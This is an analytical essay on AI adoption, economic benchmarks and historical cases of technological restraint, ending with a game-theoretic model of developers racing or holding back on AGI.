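The product people use makes a large difference to how much autonomy they give AI. Anthropic found that when people wrote a blog post or article in its chat service or Cowork, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session that produced one contained a single human message. Claude Code is built for delegation and more often uses stronger models, but people gave Claude more autonomy there even when the model was the same. This fits Morris and colleagues' view that designers and users partly choose how much autonomy an AI has.

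In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how far people had moved from ChatGPT to Codex by June 2026. The table gives the share of people in three groups who had used Codex in the previous 28 days, and Codex's share of the two products' combined output tokens (pieces of text that a model writes).

| Group | People who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
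|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Over about the same period, the share of individual Codex users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. That figure counts requests, whether or not Codex completed the task. Johnston and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's staff show what use may look like elsewhere once obstacles are removed. But the staff know the models unusually well, have no limits on their use and work for the company that sells them. OpenAI also employed or paid all of the study's authors.

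Tokens are a poor measure of how much useful work an agent does, because an agent can use many of them on a long task and still get it wrong. They also don't closely follow the value of the work. American pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet Anthropic found that conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens.

Agents are spreading beyond programming. Between February and the summer of 2026, the number of weekly Codex users at OpenAI's business customers grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. Growth that large usually starts from very few users, and coding and operating computer systems still accounted for nearly 75% of messages to agents. OpenAI says this is because software comes with clear context and with tests that show whether it works. People may therefore be most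 eager to hand over work that is easy to check, which is not the same as work that needs broad intelligence.

Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half wanted to collaborate with AI on work that felt meaningful, and just over half wanted AI to automate the tedious parts of their jobs. The respondents were regular users, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, so their hopes may not be typical. Still, many people evidently want AI to help with some of their work and do the rest for them.

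### Tests of paid work

The work people give AI systems depends partly on what the systems can do well. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to America's economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own occupations. In October 2025 the best models were "approaching industry experts" in the quality of their work. In later results on the same test, experts rated the top model's work as good as or better than a professional's about 74% of the time.

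AI agents look much less capable on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which covers 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, including architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

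When the index came out in 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Both the models and the way the researchers ran them had improved. The researchers gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise its work. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, and at that limit it would save little on a $200 job.

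One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom design, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. An automated judge, which the researchers had adjusted to match human ratings of older models, gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.25%. A customer who relied on AI to check AI's work could have overrated it in the same way.

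Projects that took people longer were not harder for the agents. They still could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. This makes it hard to summarise their ability with one number, such as the length of job they can do.

The two tests disagree so much partly because they cover different work. The Remote Labor Index includes video, sound and 3D design, and it requires agents to operate professional software, which they were weak at then. Neither result implies that AI can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't mean full automation of digital professions. The index also leaves out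 any project that requires talking to the client, so it doesn't measure collaboration and would exclude work like that of the technician who had to visit a house to find a fishing weight in a stove.

Results from September 2026 show continued progress with large gaps. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on a version of AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. OpenAI reported 41.4% on AutomationBench, so the score depends heavily on how the tester sets up and marks the work. On a test of reasoning about professional documents, Astra satisfied every requirement on 31% of attempts. It also did slightly worse than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. The difference was about 45 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale would mean losing about 56% of direct comparisons.

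Partial credit can hide how often a system fails to finish a task. OpenAI reports a score of 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, but The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists its pass rate as 30.6%. An employer who needs a finished tax return will care more about the pass rate.

AI progress on text-based work seems to be broad. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks. It found that performance rose gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of AI suddenly mastering a few while the others stayed out of reach. This is probably the best workplace evidence that developers can widen what a system does well without working on each task separately. But the study covered only tasks that a language model could attempt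 in text, so it can't show whether the same is true of other tasks.

### More code but fewer extra releases

Even when AI does part of a job very well, the customer may not get much more of the final product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched developers who started using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier and compared how much each group's activity changed. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

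| What the developer produced | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the main reason for the gap is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which means more of one is a poor replacement for the other.

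A simplified version of their model shows how strong this effect is. Let X be the amount of code that reaches a stage of production and H the human effort at that stage. If the two matter equally, an assumption made here for simplicity, the output of the stage is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code raises Y to about 1.21, and even an unlimited supply would raise it to only about 1.26. Software goes through several such stages, so the gain shrinks at each one.

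More software didn't lead to more use, either. The number of new apps grew in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have had time to find them. Many companies also write software only for their own staff, most of which the study couldn't measure. And because developers chose when to adopt the tools, the comparison is less reliable than a randomised experiment, although they found no sign that the two groups were already following different trends.

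The results give software companies a reason to automate reviewing code as well as writing it, much as Amdahl's law would suggest. That requires AI that makes fewer mistakes and can notice the ones it does make. An agent that did this only for software would remove most of the review bottleneck without being any more general than the agents these companies have now.

### Breadth, reliability and autonomy

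A hospital pharmacy could want its AI assistant to have more breadth, so that it also plans staff rotas and answers questions about employment law; more reliability, so that it misses fewer dangerous drug combinations; or more autonomy, so that it orders stock without asking. Developers can supply any of these without the others. For example, chess programs play chess very reliably but do nothing else, and early chatbots could discuss almost anything but were often wrong.

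The evidence that customers want autonomy is strong in programming and growing elsewhere, as the shift to Codex shows. The evidence that they want breadth is strong for customers as a group but weak for individual customers. Demand for reliability is harder to see, because people don't use AI much for work they can't trust it with. Managers made up 23% of the people in Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Usage data can't show whether managers don't want a machine to manage people, or want one but think Claude isn't good enough.

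Surveys offer limited evidence of what customers want. When Anthropic asked people which of their tasks AI would never be able to do, the most common reason they gave was that it lacked the judgement and awareness of context their work required. Experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. If customers would pay to fill those gaps, demand for reliability would push developers towards some of the abilities that separate current systems from people. But a pharmacist who wants AI to have better judgement about medicines doesn't necessarily want it to have better judgement in other fields.

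Models are also still far from reliable. Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. GPT-6 Astra gave a wrong answer in 51% of those cases, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A pharmacy might reasonably pay more to lower that figure than to have the model cover 1,000 new subjects.

### What the spending shows

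Worldwide corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and revenue at the leading developers grew at historically fast rates. A few countries, companies and deals accounted for much of the investment.

Spending on this scale makes AGI more likely if AGI is within reach, because it pays for more researchers, computing power and attempts. It also shows that investors expect large returns, but not that they think success is probable. An investor who pays $100 billion for a 10% chance of earning $2 trillion can expect to get back $200 billion on average, even though the project will probably fail.

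Investors in AI are not necessarily paying for AGI. The data centres that developers use to train new models can also run chatbots and coding agents, which already bring in money. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year in consumer surplus (value beyond what they paid) from generative AI. They got that value from systems well below human level at many tasks. A company could earn a good return just by making such systems cheaper and more dependable.

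The amount people spend on the engineering goal doesn't show whether it is reachable. If learning from data can't produce some human ability, companies that build bigger data centres will only find this out sooner. The general progress that Mertens and colleagues found is better evidence than any budget, because it concerns what the systems did.

Developers' returns may not last even if the technology keeps improving. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's main index at less than half the cost per task ($3.26 against $7.63). Such competition helps customers, but the company that spent billions to get there first may not recover its money. If investors then cut their spending, developers would probably first give up on the abilities that few customers pay for. A system needs many of those abilities to match people across most or all cognitive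 tasks.

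## Historical cases of technologies built, delayed and given up

Current spending shows little about what would happen if investors or governments turned against AGI. History offers some evidence, because people have gone without some technologies they considered making. Technological determinists, who think human choices barely alter the course of technology, regard such cases as rare or temporary. Much of their evidence comes from inventions that different people made independently.

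### Inventions with more than one inventor

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both took papers to the American patent office describing almost the same telephone. The office recorded Bell's papers as its fifth filing of the day and Gray's as its thirty-ninth, according to Barnett and colleagues, whose essay on full automation relies partly on such coincidences. This is an example of multiple discovery, in which people independently make the same invention or finding at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 cases. The sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. Merton added that multiple discovery was itself a multiple discovery, described repeatedly since the early 19th century.

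An invention that needs no particular inventor may not depend on anyone's choices. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly writes that if Charles Darwin had died on his famous voyage, we would now celebrate Alfred Wallace for the theory of natural selection. In a later book, Kelly (2010) takes such cases as a sign that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but never stop from running into a valley.

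Merton's own claim was more limited. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators pay attention to the problem. A ban or a loss of funding would reduce that attention, so Merton was describing discoveries that are inevitable unless stopped.

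Lists of examples also can't show how common multiple discovery is, because nobody checked all the inventions that aren't on them. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy in New Things Under the Sun, collects studies that tried to measure how often it happens.

| Evidence | Estimated rate of multiple discovery |
|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians in 1966 | about 2.5% of projects |
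| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6% at most |
| American patent applications, 1996–2012 | about 0.02% |

These rates are low, though they probably understate how many people could have made each discovery, since people who hear of a rival's success tend to drop their own attempt. Clancy calculates that if an inventor gives up on an idea and there is a 2–3% chance each year that someone else publishes it, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). But Clancy also concludes that multiple discovery is relatively common for ideas that researchers know will be important.

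Several people can independently make many of the same inventions while many other feasible inventions are missed, as a simple model shows. Suppose that an average of m people independently succeed in making each feasible invention over some period. If the number of successes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent chance events, the probability that nobody makes a given invention is e⁻ᵐ. When m is 1, about 42% of the inventions that people make have more than one inventor, yet people miss 37% of the feasible ones. When m is 5, they miss fewer than 1%.

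If AGI is within reach, its m is probably high, because thousands of researchers at competing companies are trying to build it. But the model assumes their chances of success are independent, and a chip shortage, a collapse in investment or an enforced worldwide ban would affect all of them at once. Multiple discovery is therefore good evidence that AGI doesn't depend on any one company, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on what governments and investors decide.

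Wars have provided a rough test of whether separated researchers find the same things. Clancy reports that after the First World War began, scientists' citations of papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted apart until the war ended. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. After the Cold War, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. But both sides in the Cold War developed hydrogen bombs, satellites and jet airliners, though spying helped with some of these.

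### Societies without contact

Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that developed in isolation. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separate for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, cities with street grids, currency, monumental buildings, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution.

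Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads, not pull carts. The Incas also governed millions of people without a conventional writing system, keeping records on knotted cords. Drago adds that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state.

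The similarities are still too many to be chance, but they are mostly broad, such as farming and bureaucracy. The essay makes a more specific claim, that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order". A determinist could answer that the wheel would have come into use everywhere eventually. Drago objects that no evidence could disprove this, and that a society which copies a technology from its neighbours has not invented it independently. For AI, the evidence from isolated societies suggests that most advanced societies would find ways to automate mental work, but it gives little reason to think that they would all do it with a general system rather than many specialised ones.

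Other critics of the essay stress how much can depend on one person. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. A different officer might have helped to start a nuclear war, which would have been a defeater because it could have ended computer research for generations. But his decision doesn't show that people who avoid catastrophe could easily end up with different technologies.

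### Competition as a cause

Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism that could make technology follow a set course even though people make all the decisions. Dafoe developed it in academic work on technological determinism and explained it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation:

1. A new technology appears, and each society can adopt it or ignore it.
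2. One society adopts it and becomes richer or stronger in war.
3. That society competes with the others for resources, and may attack them.
4. The others either adopt the technology too or lose their resources to societies that have.

Dafoe describes this as selection at several levels. Local tastes and ideas can decide what people build at first, economic competition limits what they can afford to keep, and military competition limits which societies survive. Leaders can also foresee defeat and act before it happens, just as engineers use a wind tunnel to find a wing's flaws without crashing a plane.

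Dafoe's main example is Japan. European traders brought guns, and Japanese craftsmen were soon making more and better ones than the Europeans, as the philosopher Andrew Feenberg writes in *On Guns and other Devices*. The Tokugawa shogunate, which ruled from the early 17th century, then gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says Japan lost the technology for roughly 200 years, but guns never vanished completely, and many farmers kept them to drive off animals. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demanded trade. The shogunate fell within 15 years, and its successors imported Western industry as fast as they could.

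Competition clearly ended Japan's restraint, but the restraint had lasted about two centuries, partly because an island is hard to invade. Barnett and colleagues write that opposition to a technology will "only delay the inevitable". That delay matters little to a determinist's opponents if it is two years, but a great deal if it is 200. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to their essay by a self-described technodeterminist, makes the same point about the stream and the valley, since some water has stayed frozen in glaciers for over a million years.

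The pressure on Japan also came from countries that had never agreed to give up guns. Dafoe's mechanism explains why one country can't easily hold out alone, but it doesn't show that countries would fail if they all held back together and could detect cheating. And competition can select only among technologies that already exist, so it explains the spread of steamships better than their invention. It can help explain an invention when people foresee the advantage and race to get it first.

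Competitive pressure also varies in strength. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up technology adoption because they fear attack or coercion. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but that a warning about falling behind an adversary can still move governments to act.

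### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common restraint is, meaning the choice to slow or not develop a technology that is feasible and wanted. One reason is that a patent office has files on Bell and Gray but none on machines that people considered and then dropped. When people do remember an abandoned project, they often assume that it could never have worked.

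Maas's examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Maas wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that the full list had about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more analysis.

That list has a selection problem of its own, because Maas was looking for restraint. Some entries may have been bad ideas. Teller's bomb had little use when smaller ones could already destroy any city. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but the electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range. To estimate how often restraint works, we would need a list of every technology that was feasible and wanted, including those that people built, and nobody has one. Individual cases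 can still show why people held back, for how long, and who refused to join them.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the "true test" of whether humanity can control technology, because nothing else gives a country comparable power. Demand was strong. The United States built the first bombs by 1945, partly because it feared that Germany would, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all had them by 1964.

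Most countries that considered getting nuclear weapons don't have any. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Cost, public opinion, pressure from allies and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 discouraged would-be nuclear powers, and many of them could rely on American protection instead. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, while North Korea joined, withdrew and then tested a bomb in 2006.

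Restraint over nuclear weapons has lasted for more than 50 years, but it has only limited how many countries have them. The claim that AGI is inevitable requires only that somebody will build it. If ten countries each had a 95% chance of holding back from building AGI for a decade, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all ten would hold back would be about 60%.

Nuclear weapons also don't show that prevention is bound to fail, since no government tried to prevent the first one. The essay's other examples don't show this either, because in each case a government was trying to control something that people already knew how to make. Catholic rulers censored printing, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s, a policy that collapsed within five years. Stopping a technology from spreading may be harder than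 stopping its first development, especially if that development takes large teams, rare equipment and many years.

Biological weapons were feasible too, and several countries had programmes by the 1960s. Military demand was weaker, because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. The United States renounced them in 1969, and an international ban came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified the ban, also made biological weapons in the 1980s. The treaty has no inspectors, so cheating was easier to hide than a nuclear reactor would be. For half a century the ban has kept most countries from making biological weapons, but the Soviet programme shows that a country may break a ban even on a weapon of doubtful use,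 if it suspects its rivals and expects not to get caught.

### Nuclear power and supersonic airliners

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts looks for cases where somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Nuclear power is one of the three cases the group had investigated by 2023.

Nuclear power was feasible by the 1950s, and countries that needed electricity had good reason to want it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that forgoing it in some countries loses $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Local protests grew into national movements, which the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima strengthened. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors, shutting the last in 2023. In the United States, safety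 rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. There was never a worldwide agreement to give up nuclear power, and France and China kept building reactors.

Opposition to nuclear power also slowed its improvement. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time total production doubles, and this happened with nuclear plants until about 1970. After that, companies built fewer plants and tried fewer new designs, so they learned less about building them cheaply. The high costs then gave governments another reason not to build any. Limiting the use of a technology can therefore slow its development, though AI Impacts is unsure how far this would apply to AI, which developers may be able to improve a great deal without selling it widely.

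Supersonic airliners were feasible as well. Concorde, built by Britain and France, carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Travellers liked the shorter flights, but few would pay the fares. The US Congress stopped funding a rival aircraft in 1971, partly because of its cost and noise, and regulators banned civil supersonic flights over American land in 1973. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Britain and France continued with Concorde but lost money on it.

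No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired. Noise rules ruled out many of the best routes, but fuel would have been expensive anyway, so deliberate restraint explains only part of the absence of supersonic passenger flights. They may return, because companies are developing new supersonic aircraft and in 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flights over land. Still, the case is some evidence against the idea that people never give up a capability once they have it.

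### Human cloning and mirror life

Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample". Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a Chinese team announced the first monkeys cloned by the same basic method in 2018. Cloning a human baby is therefore probably feasible, though it would involve many failed pregnancies and a high risk of harm to the child. Many countries have banned it, and doctors who tried it would lose their reputations and might go to prison. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement said in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but never offered proof. As far as anyone knows, no cloned baby has been born in the roughly 30 years since Dolly.

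Demand for cloning was weak, however, because most infertile couples can turn to IVF, donors or adoption, and a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any benefit. Barnett and colleagues argue that a single generation without cloning is therefore weak evidence about technologies that bring "immediate and large competitive advantages". This seems right, but it also means that nobody yet knows how well the restraint would hold against strong demand.

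Demand for recombinant DNA, a technique that combines genes from different organisms, was much stronger, and the restraint on it was much shorter. Garrison Lovely recalls in The Guardian that biologists in the 1970s first banned experiments they thought might be dangerous and then regulated them. The voluntary moratorium began in 1974, and by 1976 the American government had issued safety rules that let most of the work proceed. Biologists wanted the technique for research and medicine, and it soon became the basis of an industry.

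Mirror life is a newer case. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite-handed versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells themselves, warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and called on researchers not to create them. Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, and the scientists thought making them would take at least a decade and a large investment. Researchers have scientific reasons to want them, but chemists can make mirror-image molecules for medicines without a living mirror cell.

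No one is publicly known to have defied the warning against creating mirror life, though it is far too early to call the warning a success. If the restraint lasts, mirror life will be a better precedent than nuclear weapons for preventing an invention, because scientists objected before anyone had made it. A determinist could reply that mirror life, like cloning, has substitutes and offers little quick advantage.

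### Whether any case could refute the determinists

Barnett and colleagues argue that all these efforts succeeded because people can do without the technologies. Coal and gas make electricity, as nuclear power does, and the benefits of cloning would come too late to matter. In their view, attempts to prevent a technology's development will fail if the technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" that nothing else provides.

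The argument has a sensible core. Let V be what a technology is worth to whoever might build it, S what the best substitute is worth to them, t the number of years before the benefits arrive, and r the rate at which they discount the future. Their gain from defying a restraint, in today's money, is

(V − S) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Suppose V is $10 billion and r is 7%. If a substitute is worth $8 billion and the benefits take 20 years to arrive, the gain is about $0.5 billion. If there is no substitute and the benefits arrive in one year, the gain is about $9.3 billion, or 18 times as much. A penalty that easily deters people in the first situation may therefore fail to deter them in the second.

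Under this formula, restraint gets harder as the gain rises, but it fails only if the gain exceeds what people would lose by defying it. That loss can be very large. AI Impacts suggests that if Pfizer had deliberately infected volunteers with COVID-19 in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, the company might not have survived.

Human challenge trials are probably the hardest case for the determinists. In these trials, researchers infect volunteers on purpose, which takes less time than waiting for enough of them to catch the disease naturally, as in an ordinary vaccine trial. AI Impacts thinks that challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month sooner, and estimates the total loss from not using them at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Ethics committees have discouraged such trials since the 1970s, and nobody ran one for a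 COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several. The case is hard for determinists because the method was feasible, its benefits would have come within months, and ordinary trials could not make up the lost time.

A determinist could reply that most of the benefit would have gone to the public and little to the companies. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The reply is fair, but it adds a third exception to the original two. The determinist would need the same exception to explain geoengineering. Reflecting some sunlight back into space might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century and cost perhaps a thousandth of that, yet governments have hardly tested it. Scientists treated the subject as almost taboo for three decades, until the editor of a leading climate journal broke the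 taboo in 2006.

Drago complains that the determinists' position is unfalsifiable, because they judge how useful a technology was by whether people developed it. Determinists can certainly argue this way. When South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure, a determinist could call American protection a substitute for the bomb. If alliances, treaties and waiting all count as substitutes, no case of restraint could refute the determinists' argument. But human workers would then also count as a substitute for AGI, and the argument would no longer show that AGI is inevitable.

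But researchers could test the argument if they defined its terms in advance. They could take Maas's 160 candidates, add technologies that people did build, and ask experts who don't know the outcomes to rate each one by how much better it was than the alternatives at the time, how soon its benefits would arrive, and how much of those benefits its builder would keep. If people had given up the top-rated technologies as often as the others, the argument would be wrong. If they had given up some of them, but less often, restraint would be difficult rather than impossible.

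The test might still be inconclusive, because few technologies have ever offered a quick and overwhelming advantage. Even if each serious attempt to prevent such a technology had a 25% chance of success, five attempts would all fail about 24% of the time.

History gives some reason to expect that AGI would be harder to restrain than most of these technologies. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a project had a long way to go and nothing to sell in the meantime, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it, and that these conditions are absent or weaker for AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, much faster than with a nuclear plant. In the formula, this makes t small. V − S is less certain, because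 it depends on how much more a general system would be worth than the specialised ones people could have instead.

### Technologies that people wanted for decades

A technology can be slow to arrive even when demand is strong and nobody tries to stop it. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion, the process that powers the sun, within two decades. Governments wanted its almost unlimited fuel and have paid for research ever since. In 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, about 3.15 megajoules from 2.05, but the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. More than 70 years after Bhabha's prediction, fusion still doesn't supply homes with electricity.

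One explanation for the delay in fusion power is that people wanted it but not enough to pay for it. An American plan in 1976 set out several levels of funding, the lowest of which would never have led to a working power plant. Actual funding later fell below even that level. But governments were cautious partly because the physics kept turning out to be harder than they had hoped, and the lack of funding then slowed progress further.

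Machine translation was similarly delayed but turned out better. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six grammar rules. Some researchers expected to solve the problem within a few years. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and the government soon cut most of its funding. The committee also found that there were enough human translators to meet demand.

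From 1977, a Canadian program translated weather forecasts, which are easier to translate than ordinary text because they use a small vocabulary and repeat the same kinds of sentence. Machine translation of ordinary text became widely useful later, decades after the 1954 demonstration, once researchers had faster computers and huge collections of translated documents for programs to learn from. People had wanted it all along, so changes in demand can't explain the timing.

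This gives determinists some support, because it suggests that a technology arrives when its prerequisites do. Barnett and colleagues point out that the computing power needed for GPT-4 became available around 2020, and that OpenAI trained the model only two years later. Dafoe similarly argues that the main ideas behind neural networks depended on cheap computing, and that somebody would have found them once any PhD student could afford to experiment. Drago thinks choices mattered more, and cites Google's decision to publish the design that language models depend on instead of keeping it secret. These views are partly compatible, because cheap computing may have made the discovery hard to avoid within a few decades, while Google's choice brought it forward.

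Technologies can also appear long after their prerequisites do. The physicist Charles Townes invented the maser, the forerunner of the laser, by combining science and technology that had been available for decades, as Brian Potter recounts in an article quoted by (Roughly) Daily. Weavers had worked for about 5,000 years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and Maas thinks people could have made that simple device much earlier. AGI might similarly need an idea that nobody has had yet, or researchers might already have everything they need.

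## Competition between developers and attempts to slow down

If researchers already have every idea they need, whether anyone builds AGI depends mainly on what a few companies and governments decide. Many people at those companies think their own decision makes little difference, because a competitor would go ahead without them. Anthropic's version of this argument, quoted by the legal site Lawfare, is that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders.

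The claim that AGI will come regardless of what Anthropic does is much weaker than the claim that it will come regardless of what everyone does. Suppose five companies are racing to build AGI, each only because it expects the other four to race. Each is right that AGI would come without it, but if all five stopped expecting the others to race, none of them would. The fact that no single company can prevent AGI therefore doesn't make it inevitable whatever people do. It can make AGI hard to stop, and how hard depends on what each company stands to gain or lose.

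### Why each company races

In a hypothetical case, two companies, A and B, must each choose between racing to build AGI and holding back. The table lists both companies' scores for the four possible outcomes, with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A scores 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the AI industry this way. So does Connor Martin, a national security specialist,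 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

### When racing could ruin the winner

Racing alone is a company's best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, but it may not be if the company could lose control of what it builds. If racing alone carries a 10% chance of a disaster that would lower the company's score by 20 points, its expected score falls from 4 to 2.

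| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A races | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure that B will hold back, A now does best by holding back too. If A is sure that B will race, A should still race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Mutual restraint is stable, but so is a race, and trust decides between them. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's expected scores are

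- holding back: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- racing: 2p + 2(1 − p) = 2

A should therefore hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. A needs less trust in B when the danger is greater. If the chance of disaster were 20%, A would need to be only 25% confident that B would hold back. If the chance of disaster were below 5%, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

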